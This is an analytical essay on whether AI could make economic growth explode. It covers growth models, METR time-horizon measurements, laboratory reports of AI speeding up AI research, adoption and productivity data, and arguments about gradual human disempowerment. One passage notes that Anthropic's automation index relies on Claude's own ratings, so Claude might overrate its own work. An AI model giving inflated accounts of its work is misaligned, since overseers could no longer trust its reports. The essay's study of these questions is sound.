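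Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, judge several of the objections unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They take more seriously the objection that automation could be slow. If full automation raised output a hundredfold, but over a long enough period, annual growth would stay well below explosive levels. But they argue that automation would be slow only if developers needed far more computing power and data to automate everything than to begin accelerating growth.

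They also show that when tasks are complementary, more of the gains come towards the end. In the example with σ = 0.5 and mobile workers, suppose AI takes over another tenth of the original tasks every decade.

| Decade | Tasks automated by its end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 2.1% |
| 5th | 50% | 3.7% |
| 8th | 80% | 8.4% |
| 9th | 90% | 14.9% |
| 10th | 100% | No limit |

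Automation proceeds at the same pace throughout, but growth looks normal at first. Unlike in Aghion's steady-growth example, AI automates a tenth of the *original* tasks each decade, and so a growing fraction of those that remain.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power and AI progress, combined these pieces in *GATE* (2025), a model of AI development and the wider economy. In the model, spending on chips and better algorithms lets AI do a larger share of tasks. This raises output, and people can invest part of the increase in more chips. The model is useful for checking whether a scenario is consistent, for example whether an economy could afford the chips its automation would require. Its forecasts can be no better than its assumption about how the share of tasks AI can do grows with computing power, and nobody has observed more than the early part of that relation.

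### When research feeds on itself

Better technology can also speed up research. The equation that MacAskill and Moorhouse use is one version of

d*A*/d*t* = δ *A*^φ *S*^λ

where *A* is again technology, *S* is research effort and δ is a constant. Their version sets λ, which allows for duplicated work, at 0.75 and φ at −1.4. A positive φ would mean that earlier discoveries make new ones easier instead of harder.

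With human researchers, *S* depends mainly on population and education. If AI does the research, and a given improvement in technology allows a proportional increase in AI researchers, then *S* = *cA* for some constant *c*. Substituting this and dividing by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

*g* = δ *c*^λ *A*^(λ+φ−1)

Growth accelerates if the last exponent is positive. When φ is below 1, this is the same as saying that λ/(1−φ) is above 1.

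| λ | φ | λ/(1−φ) | Growth rate each time technology doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 0.33 | Falls to a quarter |
| 0.75 | −1.4 | 0.31 | Falls to about a third |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | Rises by 41% |

Jones and Tonetti use the values in the top row, which they take from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others. MacAskill and Moorhouse use those in the second. Both ratios are far below 1, so the loop would die out if it worked only through *A*. The two ratios are close, but they are probably based on the same evidence about American research, so neither does much to confirm the other.

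That evidence is also too shaky to settle which side of the threshold AI software is on. Economists infer the ratio by comparing research spending or the number of researchers with later productivity growth, but it is hard to know which research caused which growth. An average for the whole economy may be wrong for AI software, where improvement has been much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an even chance that a software loop would accelerate, which amounts to a median estimate of about 1 for the equivalent ratio in software.

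Growth in the wider economy could explode even with a ratio of a third, because better technology also raises output, and people can spend the extra output on machines and research. Jones and Tonetti multiply the ratio by a second term that accounts for this reinvestment and for how strongly new ideas improve machines. The product, which they call Φ, must exceed 1 for growth to explode.

In their slow case the second term is about 2.8 and Φ is 0.95. In the fast case it is about 6.2 and Φ is 2.06. When Φ is below 1, growth in output per person eventually settles at

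Φ*n* ÷ (1−Φ)

where *n* is population growth. With Φ = 0.95 and population growth of 1 per cent a year, this gives the 19 per cent in the table of their two futures. With Φ = 0.90 it gives 9 per cent, and with a constant population it gives zero. A small error in an estimate that nobody can make precisely would therefore change the long-run forecast beyond recognition.

### Experiments, energy, laws, care and chips

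Physical experiments are the most obvious limit on AI research outside computing. A company can test a thousand new batteries at the same time, but each must still be charged hundreds of times, and wheat takes just as long to ripen when an AI runs the trial. The simulations that MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest would help most where scientists already have accurate theories, and least in medicine, because bodies are hard to simulate. Slow experiments probably make it less likely that every field will see a century of progress in a decade, but they would do much less to hold back an acceleration in computing and robotics.

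Energy and materials are a firmer limit over the long run. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources. But the Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from the sun as people use, so energy use could grow by 30 per cent a year for about 35 years before it reached that amount. Physics therefore leaves room for a decade or two of explosive growth. It is more doubtful whether people could build power stations, mines and grids that fast, and the first attempts would push up prices. *From AI boom to economic bust*, a Korea Times opinion piece by an Oxford researcher, predicts that data centres will raise energy costs and keep interest rates higher than they would otherwise be.

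Governments could also forbid much of the automation or require people to approve it. This could stop explosive growth in one country, but would be harder to do everywhere. If a region with a tenth of world output grew at 30 per cent a year while everywhere else grew at 3 per cent, it would produce more than half of the world's output after ten years. Other governments would then be under great pressure to copy it. They could instead slow it by refusing to sell it chips, fuel or minerals, so regulation would be a strong obstacle if the main powers agreed, but a fairly weak one otherwise.

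People may also want other people to do certain jobs. Jones and Tonetti mention caring for someone with dementia at night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. In their model, if a fixed share of tasks always needs people, growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people get better at those tasks. If that share is 5 per cent, machines with infinite productivity at the rest could first raise output 20-fold with σ at 0.5, but only 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3. Ordinary growth of 3 per cent a year would achieve a 3.6-fold rise in about 43 years.

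The Korea Times uses simpler arithmetic. Manufacturing, law and banking make up about 20 per cent of the British and American economies, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by 20 per cent. Even that may be too high, because people would not want twice as many contracts and bank loans at today's prices. With σ = 0.5, the gain would be about 13 per cent. But the estimate depends on AI doing little for care, construction or hospitality, which is a reasonable assumption for chatbots but much less so for capable robots. Some jobs on Jones and Tonetti's list, such as professional sport, need a person by definition, while others need only competence and patience.

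*Beware arguments from cost disease* (2025) points out that the economy can grow slowly overall while large parts of it change radically and living standards rise greatly. If AI made medicine nearly free, spending on it might fall, and output figures would barely reflect the extra years of healthy life. Demand for human services could therefore prevent explosive growth in the measured economy even if AI transformed civilisation.

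The last obstacle is that AI research itself needs chips to test ideas, so a laboratory with a million AI researchers and a fixed number of chips might leave most of them waiting. Suppose that research costs are half thinking and half computing. Unlimited thinking would double the pace of research if σ is 0.5, but raise it by only a third if σ is 0.3. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such limit. Small experiments can partly replace large ones, and better algorithms get more out of each chip, but some discoveries can only be made with very large models. Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for AI research, and this may be the most important unknown in the software loop. Laboratories can also buy more chips, which weakens the limit but makes the pace of progress depend on factories and power stations again.

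### What early data could show

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) that experts disagree more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how soon it will arrive. Better AI test scores would therefore leave much of the dispute unresolved. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) similarly attributes the disagreement between economists and AI researchers largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

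Total economic growth is a weak early test of whether automation will make growth explode. In Jones and Tonetti's fast case, American growth is above 6 per cent by 2030, so that case will be wrong if growth is still about 2 per cent then. But in their slow case, an economy whose growth will eventually explode and one that will always need people follow almost the same path for 75 years, so official productivity data could remain unremarkable for a long time in either economy.

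Spending shares should be more informative, because they indicate whether tasks are complements. If AI makes legal research very cheap and clients spend a smaller share of their budgets on it, σ is probably below 1. If they buy so much more that its share rises, the weak-link models underestimate the gains, at least for that work. Computers have fitted the weak-link pattern so far. Jones observes that information technology has stayed at a few per cent of American value added since the 1980s, although computers are now everywhere.

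The share of income that goes to owners of capital is another signal. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, it rises towards 100 per cent if machines eventually do everything, falls towards zero if some tasks always need people, and stays at about 36 per cent in between. In American private business, it rose from 33 per cent in 2000 to 42 per cent in 2023. Full automation would also raise the share, but most of this rise came before modern AI, and other causes such as weaker competition could explain it.

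AI laboratories offer the quickest test of the research loop, because their research effort is growing fast. The test would require separate measurements of research effort (including work by AI systems), improvement in algorithms and the number of chips. If ten times the effort on the same chips brings only slightly faster progress, computing power is the bottleneck or researchers are mostly duplicating one another's work. If each doubling of effort keeps at least doubling the software's performance, the ratio is at least 1 in AI research, where it matters most.

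## What AI can do and how far it has spread by late 2026

By late 2026, the best AI systems could finish some programming tasks that take a skilled person more than a working day. Meanwhile, output per hour in American business was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, slower growth than in the late 1990s. People who expect AI to make this century a turning point tend to start from the programming results, while those who call AI a normal technology tend to start from the productivity figure. They disagree about how quickly the use of AI will catch up with its abilities, and whether tests overstate those abilities.

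### How METR measures time horizons

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes with a stated success rate. METR researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because benchmark scores reveal little about what a model could do in practice. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. The curve can be written as

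*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Released | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
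| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.6 are the rounded ones given in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.6 months, faster than the seven months METR had found for 2019 to 2025. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.5 to 5.6 months. Horizons have clearly grown very fast, but one or two recent models aren't enough to show whether the growth has sped up again.

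The 50 per cent standard also makes the models look more dependable than they are. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80 per cent horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The curve through these two points has a *k* of about 0.58 and gives implied horizons for stricter standards.

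| Success rate required | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes (calculated) |
| 99% | 7 seconds (calculated) |

The bottom row is not a measurement. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that testing at 99 per cent would require many more tasks, all very short. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate. The 80 per cent horizon had reached about four hours with Mythos Preview. An employer who can easily check the work may accept a 50 per cent success rate, while one who can't will care much more about the lower rows.

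### What the tasks leave out

METR has few tasks long enough to test the newest models. When METR released the current version of its test, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the others take (METR, 2026). It now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Mythos Preview's figure therefore suggests mainly that the model was too capable for the test to measure reliably.

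The human times are probably too long as well. The testers don't know the projects they work on, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who wrote the code might finish much faster. A 2-hour horizon also means an even chance of success on average across 2-hour tasks, not on each one. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

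Witkin objects more harshly in *Against the METR graph* that METR took its human times from a small and biased sample of its peers, and that hardly any of the tasks penalise mistakes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the graph covers only software and that a test requiring 50 per cent success doesn't address reliability at all. He also thinks much of the recent gain came from tools attached to the models, such as code interpreters, rather than from larger models. That distinction matters for forecasting the effect of more computing power, but an employer would get the same work done either way.

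METR has since tried to meet some of these objections. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. On tasks that a computer can check, some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

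A plausible cause of this difference is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where success is quick and easy to confirm. Developers can check a program by running its tests, but researchers may not know for a year whether a new research direction was a good one.

### A mathematics test that lasted fourteen months

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned to be extremely hard. At its launch in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, then solved the last problem that had defeated every AI model, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell strong models apart. (QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported this in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.)

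The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problem set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. The correction reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some of the early failures may have been right answers to faulty questions. Errors on that scale might have halved the early score, but they wouldn't explain a rise from 5 per cent to nearly 100.

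Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks, still calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that a system trained mainly on text lacks a working understanding of the physical world. The models' mathematics results cannot refute that, but they are evidence against any broader claim that such models cannot reason, at least where someone can check the answer.

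### What the laboratories report about their own research

The test scores matter most to the turning-point view if AI can use the same abilities to improve AI. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish figures on this, but they collect the data themselves, choose what to release, and want customers and investors to believe in their products.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. This estimate, the company's R&D Automation Index, relies on ratings by its own models, so any tendency of Claude to overrate Claude's work would inflate the result.

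OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the term refers to a system that carries out well-defined tasks, some of which would take a researcher several days, while people set priorities, assess the results and decide what to release.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the share of research tasks its agents completed alone had risen between March and October, from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a training run, 35 per cent at launching one, and 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users.

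Part of the rise in the agents' success rate may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, as OpenAI acknowledges in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). If researchers stop handing over tasks the agents can't do, the success rate will go up even if the model hasn't changed. People may also give better agents harder work, which would push the rate down.

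OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. At the company's public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and the heaviest-using tenth each used at least $23,000 worth. But these figures measure only effort, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity does not by itself establish faster scientific progress.

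Researchers also told OpenAI where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. Staff working on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named. Some of those who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant, and one credited it with key insights. These are a few people's recollections, but they fit METR's finding that models are weakest at judging what is worth doing.

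### Has AI made Anthropic twice as fast?

In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version of the report, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

METR researchers then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models.

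The public evidence for the doubling comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that the company had not simply increased its training compute faster. METR estimated very roughly that AI assistance caused 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

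This result has several limitations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI has improved most. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main question of how much of the speed-up AI caused.

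In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports a rival explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and growth in other inputs appear to account for much of the acceleration. This can be consistent with METR's point about training compute, because a laboratory can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Naam adds that part of Anthropic's public gain came from catching up with its rivals.

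OpenAI's progress is a useful comparison because its researchers use similar tools. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's frontier has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17 per cent faster. It is an average that includes months when OpenAI's agents were much weaker, so it could hide a recent jump. So far, though, the evidence for a doubling comes from one company.

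A doubled pace also wouldn't prove that the process can sustain itself. According to growth theory, it can do so only if each round of improvement more than makes up for the growing difficulty of the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July 2026 note for METR by Whitfill and Cunningham, discusses a new model of this condition. METR saw no bottleneck in computing, data or algorithms that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the assessment.

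### Shorter tasks in real laboratories

Naam mainly argues that AI performs far less impressively on work inside the laboratories than on benchmarks. He calculates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80 per cent success. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The 16-minute figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

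Some of this gap arises because the estimates are based on different people. The laboratories estimate how long their own researchers would take, and Naam says an expert can be up to ten times faster than the people METR pays. Even after adjusting for the full factor of ten, benchmark horizons are still three or four times too long. The rest of the gap may arise because tasks in real projects are messier, with no clear end, and depend on what colleagues are doing.

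METR has also compared agents with people by cost. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. METR estimates that each further 1 per cent improvement takes the volunteers about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per attempt to improve on a recent record. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, improved it by about 1 and 1.5 per cent. *METR introduces a new metric*, published by The Decoder, reports that agents were cheaper than people only for budgets below a limit that ranged from nothing to $3,300, depending on the model. The test was hard because the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, and newer models might do better.

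In Kirgis and colleagues' case studies, agents likewise managed the engineering but not the research. Agents are already useful for a well-specified piece of research, but much less so for a whole project. This helps explain how AI could double the pace at Anthropic without working alone, since METR heard that most of the gain came from assisting people.

The best-known statement of what might come next is a September 2026 paper by more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

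METR's series gives a similar date. Three months of full-time work is about 520 hours, five doublings from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in early 2026. That length would be reached in early 2028 if each doubling takes 4.6 months, or in early 2029 if each takes seven. But these horizons measure 50 per cent success on tidy tasks. If horizons on real research stay several times shorter, the date will be a year or so later, and later still if judgement improves more slowly than coding. The signatories' seniority shows that people inside the leading laboratories take the possibility seriously, but it can't replace evidence that the trend will continue.

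### About one American firm in five uses AI

The United States Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. Until late 2025 it asked whether they had used AI to produce goods or services, and about a tenth said yes. It then began asking about use in any business function, which would include a manager drafting emails, and the share rose to about 18 per cent within weeks. Most of that increase came from the new wording, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

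On the new question alone, the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate, half would use it by about 2031. The series could understate AI's importance in the economy because it gives a corner shop the same weight as a large bank, or overstate it because it counts a firm as a user however little it does with AI.

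AI has spread quickly by historical standards in the four years since ChatGPT. Electric motors took about 25 years to supply a quarter of American factory power. The comparison makes AI adoption look more advanced than it is, because running a factory on electricity took a far greater commitment than buying an office a chatbot subscription.

### More code without as many more products

AI's effects should appear first in the software industry, since programmers adopted it early and their work is easy to deliver. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). If both figures applied to the same developers, each release would involve more than twice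 as much coding activity as before.

This is consistent with a bottleneck, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it, and users have no more hours in the day than before. Some of the extra code may also have value that downloads don't measure, for example if it makes an existing app more reliable.

At Anthropic, too, code output has grown more than results. By the company's own figures, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this rise implies at least a doubling of researchers' effective output, if the average line of code is as good as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling. Even METR's later estimate, which uses a different starting period, pairs the eightfold rise in code with only about a doubling in the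 pace of progress.

People's impressions of their own speed are an even worse guide. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. For March 2025, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value by a factor of 1.3. METR suspects that even these estimates of value are too high.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

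Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen produced the most widely discussed evidence that AI is affecting employment. In 2025 they used American payroll records to show that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, relative to less exposed jobs. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment of these young workers 19 per cent below that of their peers but reports no comparable effect across the workforce.

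AI could produce this pattern by doing the routine work that companies used to give to beginners. Experienced workers would be safer because they know things about their employer and its customers that no manual contains. But other explanations fit the same pattern:

- Interest rates rose sharply from 2022, which hit technology companies especially hard.
- Many of those companies had hired too many people during the pandemic and then stopped taking on beginners.
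- A change in American tax law in 2022 made it more expensive to employ software developers.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried to deal with the first two by comparing workers within the same company, so that a general hiring freeze would affect both sides of the comparison. But a company short of money may still cut junior programmers before junior accountants, so this doesn't remove the problem. The timing also fits the AI explanation poorly, since part of the decline came when AI models could do little programming alone. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep growing as models improve, even while interest rates and hiring recover.

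### American productivity in the third quarter

In November 2026, newspapers reported the Bureau of Labor Statistics' announcement that productivity had grown by 3.6 per cent in the third quarter. That figure is an annual rate. Output per hour rose by about 0.9 per cent in three months, which would come to 3.6 per cent if it continued for a full year. Productivity grew by 2.1 per cent over the whole year, according to the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

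| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2% |
| Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 2.1% |
| Third quarter 2026 alone, at an annual rate | 3.6% |

Growth has picked up since the 2010s, but the faster period began three years before ChatGPT's release, and growth in the latest year was no higher than in the rest of that period. The earlier, slower period also included the financial crisis. Quarterly figures are unreliable too. When the Bureau published the new data, it revised the previous quarter's annual rate from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent (The Tribune, 2026).

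Such revisions could easily hide AI's effect on productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a figure of 0.5 to 3.5 per cent for the share of working hours in which people used AI in August 2024. If AI saved a quarter of that time and people used the saved time to produce more, productivity would be between 0.1 and 0.9 per cent higher in total. The bottom of that range is smaller than the recent revision to a single quarter, while the top would be a substantial part of the improvement since 2022. AI use has grown since August 2024, but the hours and savings are still uncertain.

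To find AI's contribution, economists would need to compare industries or companies that adopted it with similar ones that did not, and follow them for years. Even then, the comparison could overstate AI's effect, because well-run companies may adopt it earlier and would have grown faster anyway.

Workers received 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter, the lowest labour share since the series began in 1947. The share falls when real hourly pay grows more slowly than output per hour, and real hourly pay rose by only 1.0 per cent over the past year. Most of the decline in labour's share came before modern AI, though a falling share is also what one would expect if machines were replacing people. Some of the latest fall may reflect unusually large profits at chip makers and cloud companies during the investment boom.

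### Building data centres and using them

AI already affects economic growth because companies are spending so much to build it. American output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent and spending on software at 9.6 per cent, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026).

This boost occurs whether or not AI is useful. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so measured output rises by $4 billion even if the building never opens. If the company builds an identical centre the next year, it again contributes $4 billion to output but adds nothing to growth, because the contribution hasn't changed. Construction can therefore raise growth only while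 spending keeps increasing. American home building, meanwhile, shrank at a rate of 3.3 per cent as data centres competed with it for resources.

Gains from using AI, unlike those from construction, could continue after construction had stopped. A law firm might handle more cases with the same staff, for example, or a hospital might treat more patients. These gains would appear as higher productivity in industries that buy AI, but national statistics don't yet show them clearly. A construction boom suggests that investors expect large gains from the use of AI. Railway investors in Victorian Britain also expected large gains, and many lost their money even though the railways turned out to be very useful.

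### How the predictions compare

The turning-point view's predictions have held up best inside AI laboratories. Its supporters predicted that AI would start to speed up its own development, and METR's assessment is the strongest outside evidence so far that it has. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concludes that progress is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Naam finds that the same scenario overestimated by more than a hundredfold the length of real tasks AI could do. Both can be right, because the acceleration seems to have come earlier than in the scenario, and with AI that is far less independent. Outside the laboratories there is no sign of the faster economic growth the view predicts, though even in Jones and Tonetti's fast case growth doesn't exceed 6 per cent until 2030.

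Narayanan and Kapoor expected test scores to run well ahead of practical use, and the figures on software releases and adoption fit that prediction closely. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. But he and Narayanan also wrote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. A doubling in which people still choose the direction falls short of recursive self-improvement, but it is closer than a reader of their 2025 essay would have expected by now.

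Statistics on output and employment provide little evidence about whether human–AI dealings will define the century. Work inside AI laboratories may be an early example of one form those dealings could take. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once. When asked to choose between working with the newest internal model and having a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model, 27 of 28 preferred the newest model. They are a tiny, very unusual group with every reason to like the product, but they were choosing between an AI system and a human colleague.

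## Whether institutions would still depend on people

Someone who would rather work with an AI system than with an engineer has less reason to care what engineers want. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this thought to whole societies. Economies, cultures and states have looked after people partly because they could not run without them, and AI could slowly end that dependence. The argument has these steps:

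1. Governments and companies need people's work, taxes and military service.
2. People can therefore put pressure on them by striking, resigning, emigrating or refusing to fight, even in countries where nobody votes.
3. AI systems and robots become a cheaper way to get the same things, so it matters less if people withhold them.
4. Governments and companies can then neglect people at little cost, and those that go on paying for human labour fall behind their rivals.

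The first two steps fit industrial Britain fairly well, since workers there gained votes and union rights while employers and armies needed them. The third depends on how capable and cheap AI becomes. The fourth is the most disputed, because it assumes that people have no other leverage over those in power. None of this requires an AI system to seek power or anyone to plan it.

| | What people supply | How this gives them influence | What AI could change |
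|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | Employers have to pay them and shops have to please them | AI does the work, and companies sell more to one another |
| State | Taxes, soldiers, police and officials | Governments need a productive and mostly cooperative population | Taxes come from AI companies, and software does the administration and enforcement |
| Culture | Ideas, news and conversation | Ideas spread only if people pass them on | AI systems write much of what people read, and exchange ideas with one another |

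The row on culture is the least obvious. In the past, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children would shrink, leaving fewer people to hold those beliefs. If machines did the work, a belief could spread widely even if it greatly harmed the people who held it.

Public knowledge could also suffer in a more ordinary way. A ministry that asks for views on a new motorway might receive a hundred thousand well-argued letters and be unable to tell how many people wrote them. It would probably use AI to read them, so an official would be unlikely to see a letter that a resident had spent an evening writing.

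Kulveit and colleagues worry most about how the three systems affect one another. People usually use one to correct another, as when voters make governments regulate companies or journalists expose dishonest ministers. But if AI companies paid most of the taxes, a government would hesitate to regulate them, and the same companies could pay for content that makes the arrangement seem natural. People would then have lost influence in all three systems and could no longer use one to correct another.

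The change might begin well before AI could replace anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects that workers will at first compete with other workers who have AI assistants. If the assisted workers win because they are faster, and their output reflects the assistant's priorities more than their own, important work could drift away from what people value even while everyone still has a job.

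### Oil states and the "intelligence curse"

Some governments already get much of their money without needing their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares a future economy run by AI with countries that live off oil or minerals. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to build schools, because educated people earn more and pay more tax. A government funded by oil or minerals doesn't recover the expense this way. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive to build schools more than oil does, since oil runs out and an oil state still needs people as soldiers and officials.

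Governments could still have enough money if AI reduced the share of national income paid as wages. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of a country's income and profits 40 per cent, and the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 20 per cent. It collects 26 per cent of national income, more than two thirds of it from wages. If AI pushes the wage share down to 10 per cent, the government collects 21 per cent, and if the economy has also doubled in size, its revenue has risen by more than half. But only a seventh of that revenue now comes from wages, so a general strike would affect the budget far less than before.

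Data centres can already produce a lot with few employees. A column in The Irish Times describes one in Virginia that costs $10 billion to build and should sustain about 100 jobs. That count excludes the builders and everyone whose work the computers help with, so it does not show that AI destroys jobs overall.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the corporate tax share rose towards those levels, it would be a sign that the curse they describe was developing, though a few very profitable years for chip makers could also raise it.

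Norway is the obvious counterexample. It has a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per citizen, and is among the best places in the world to live. Drago and Laine reply that Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and they cite research in which countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the political damage that oil did elsewhere. This is encouraging for rich democracies facing AI, but the Norwegian government still gets about 70 per cent of its revenue from other sources and needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army. Norway shows that good institutions can handle a windfall while the state still depends on its people, but not that they could do so if AI removed that dependence.

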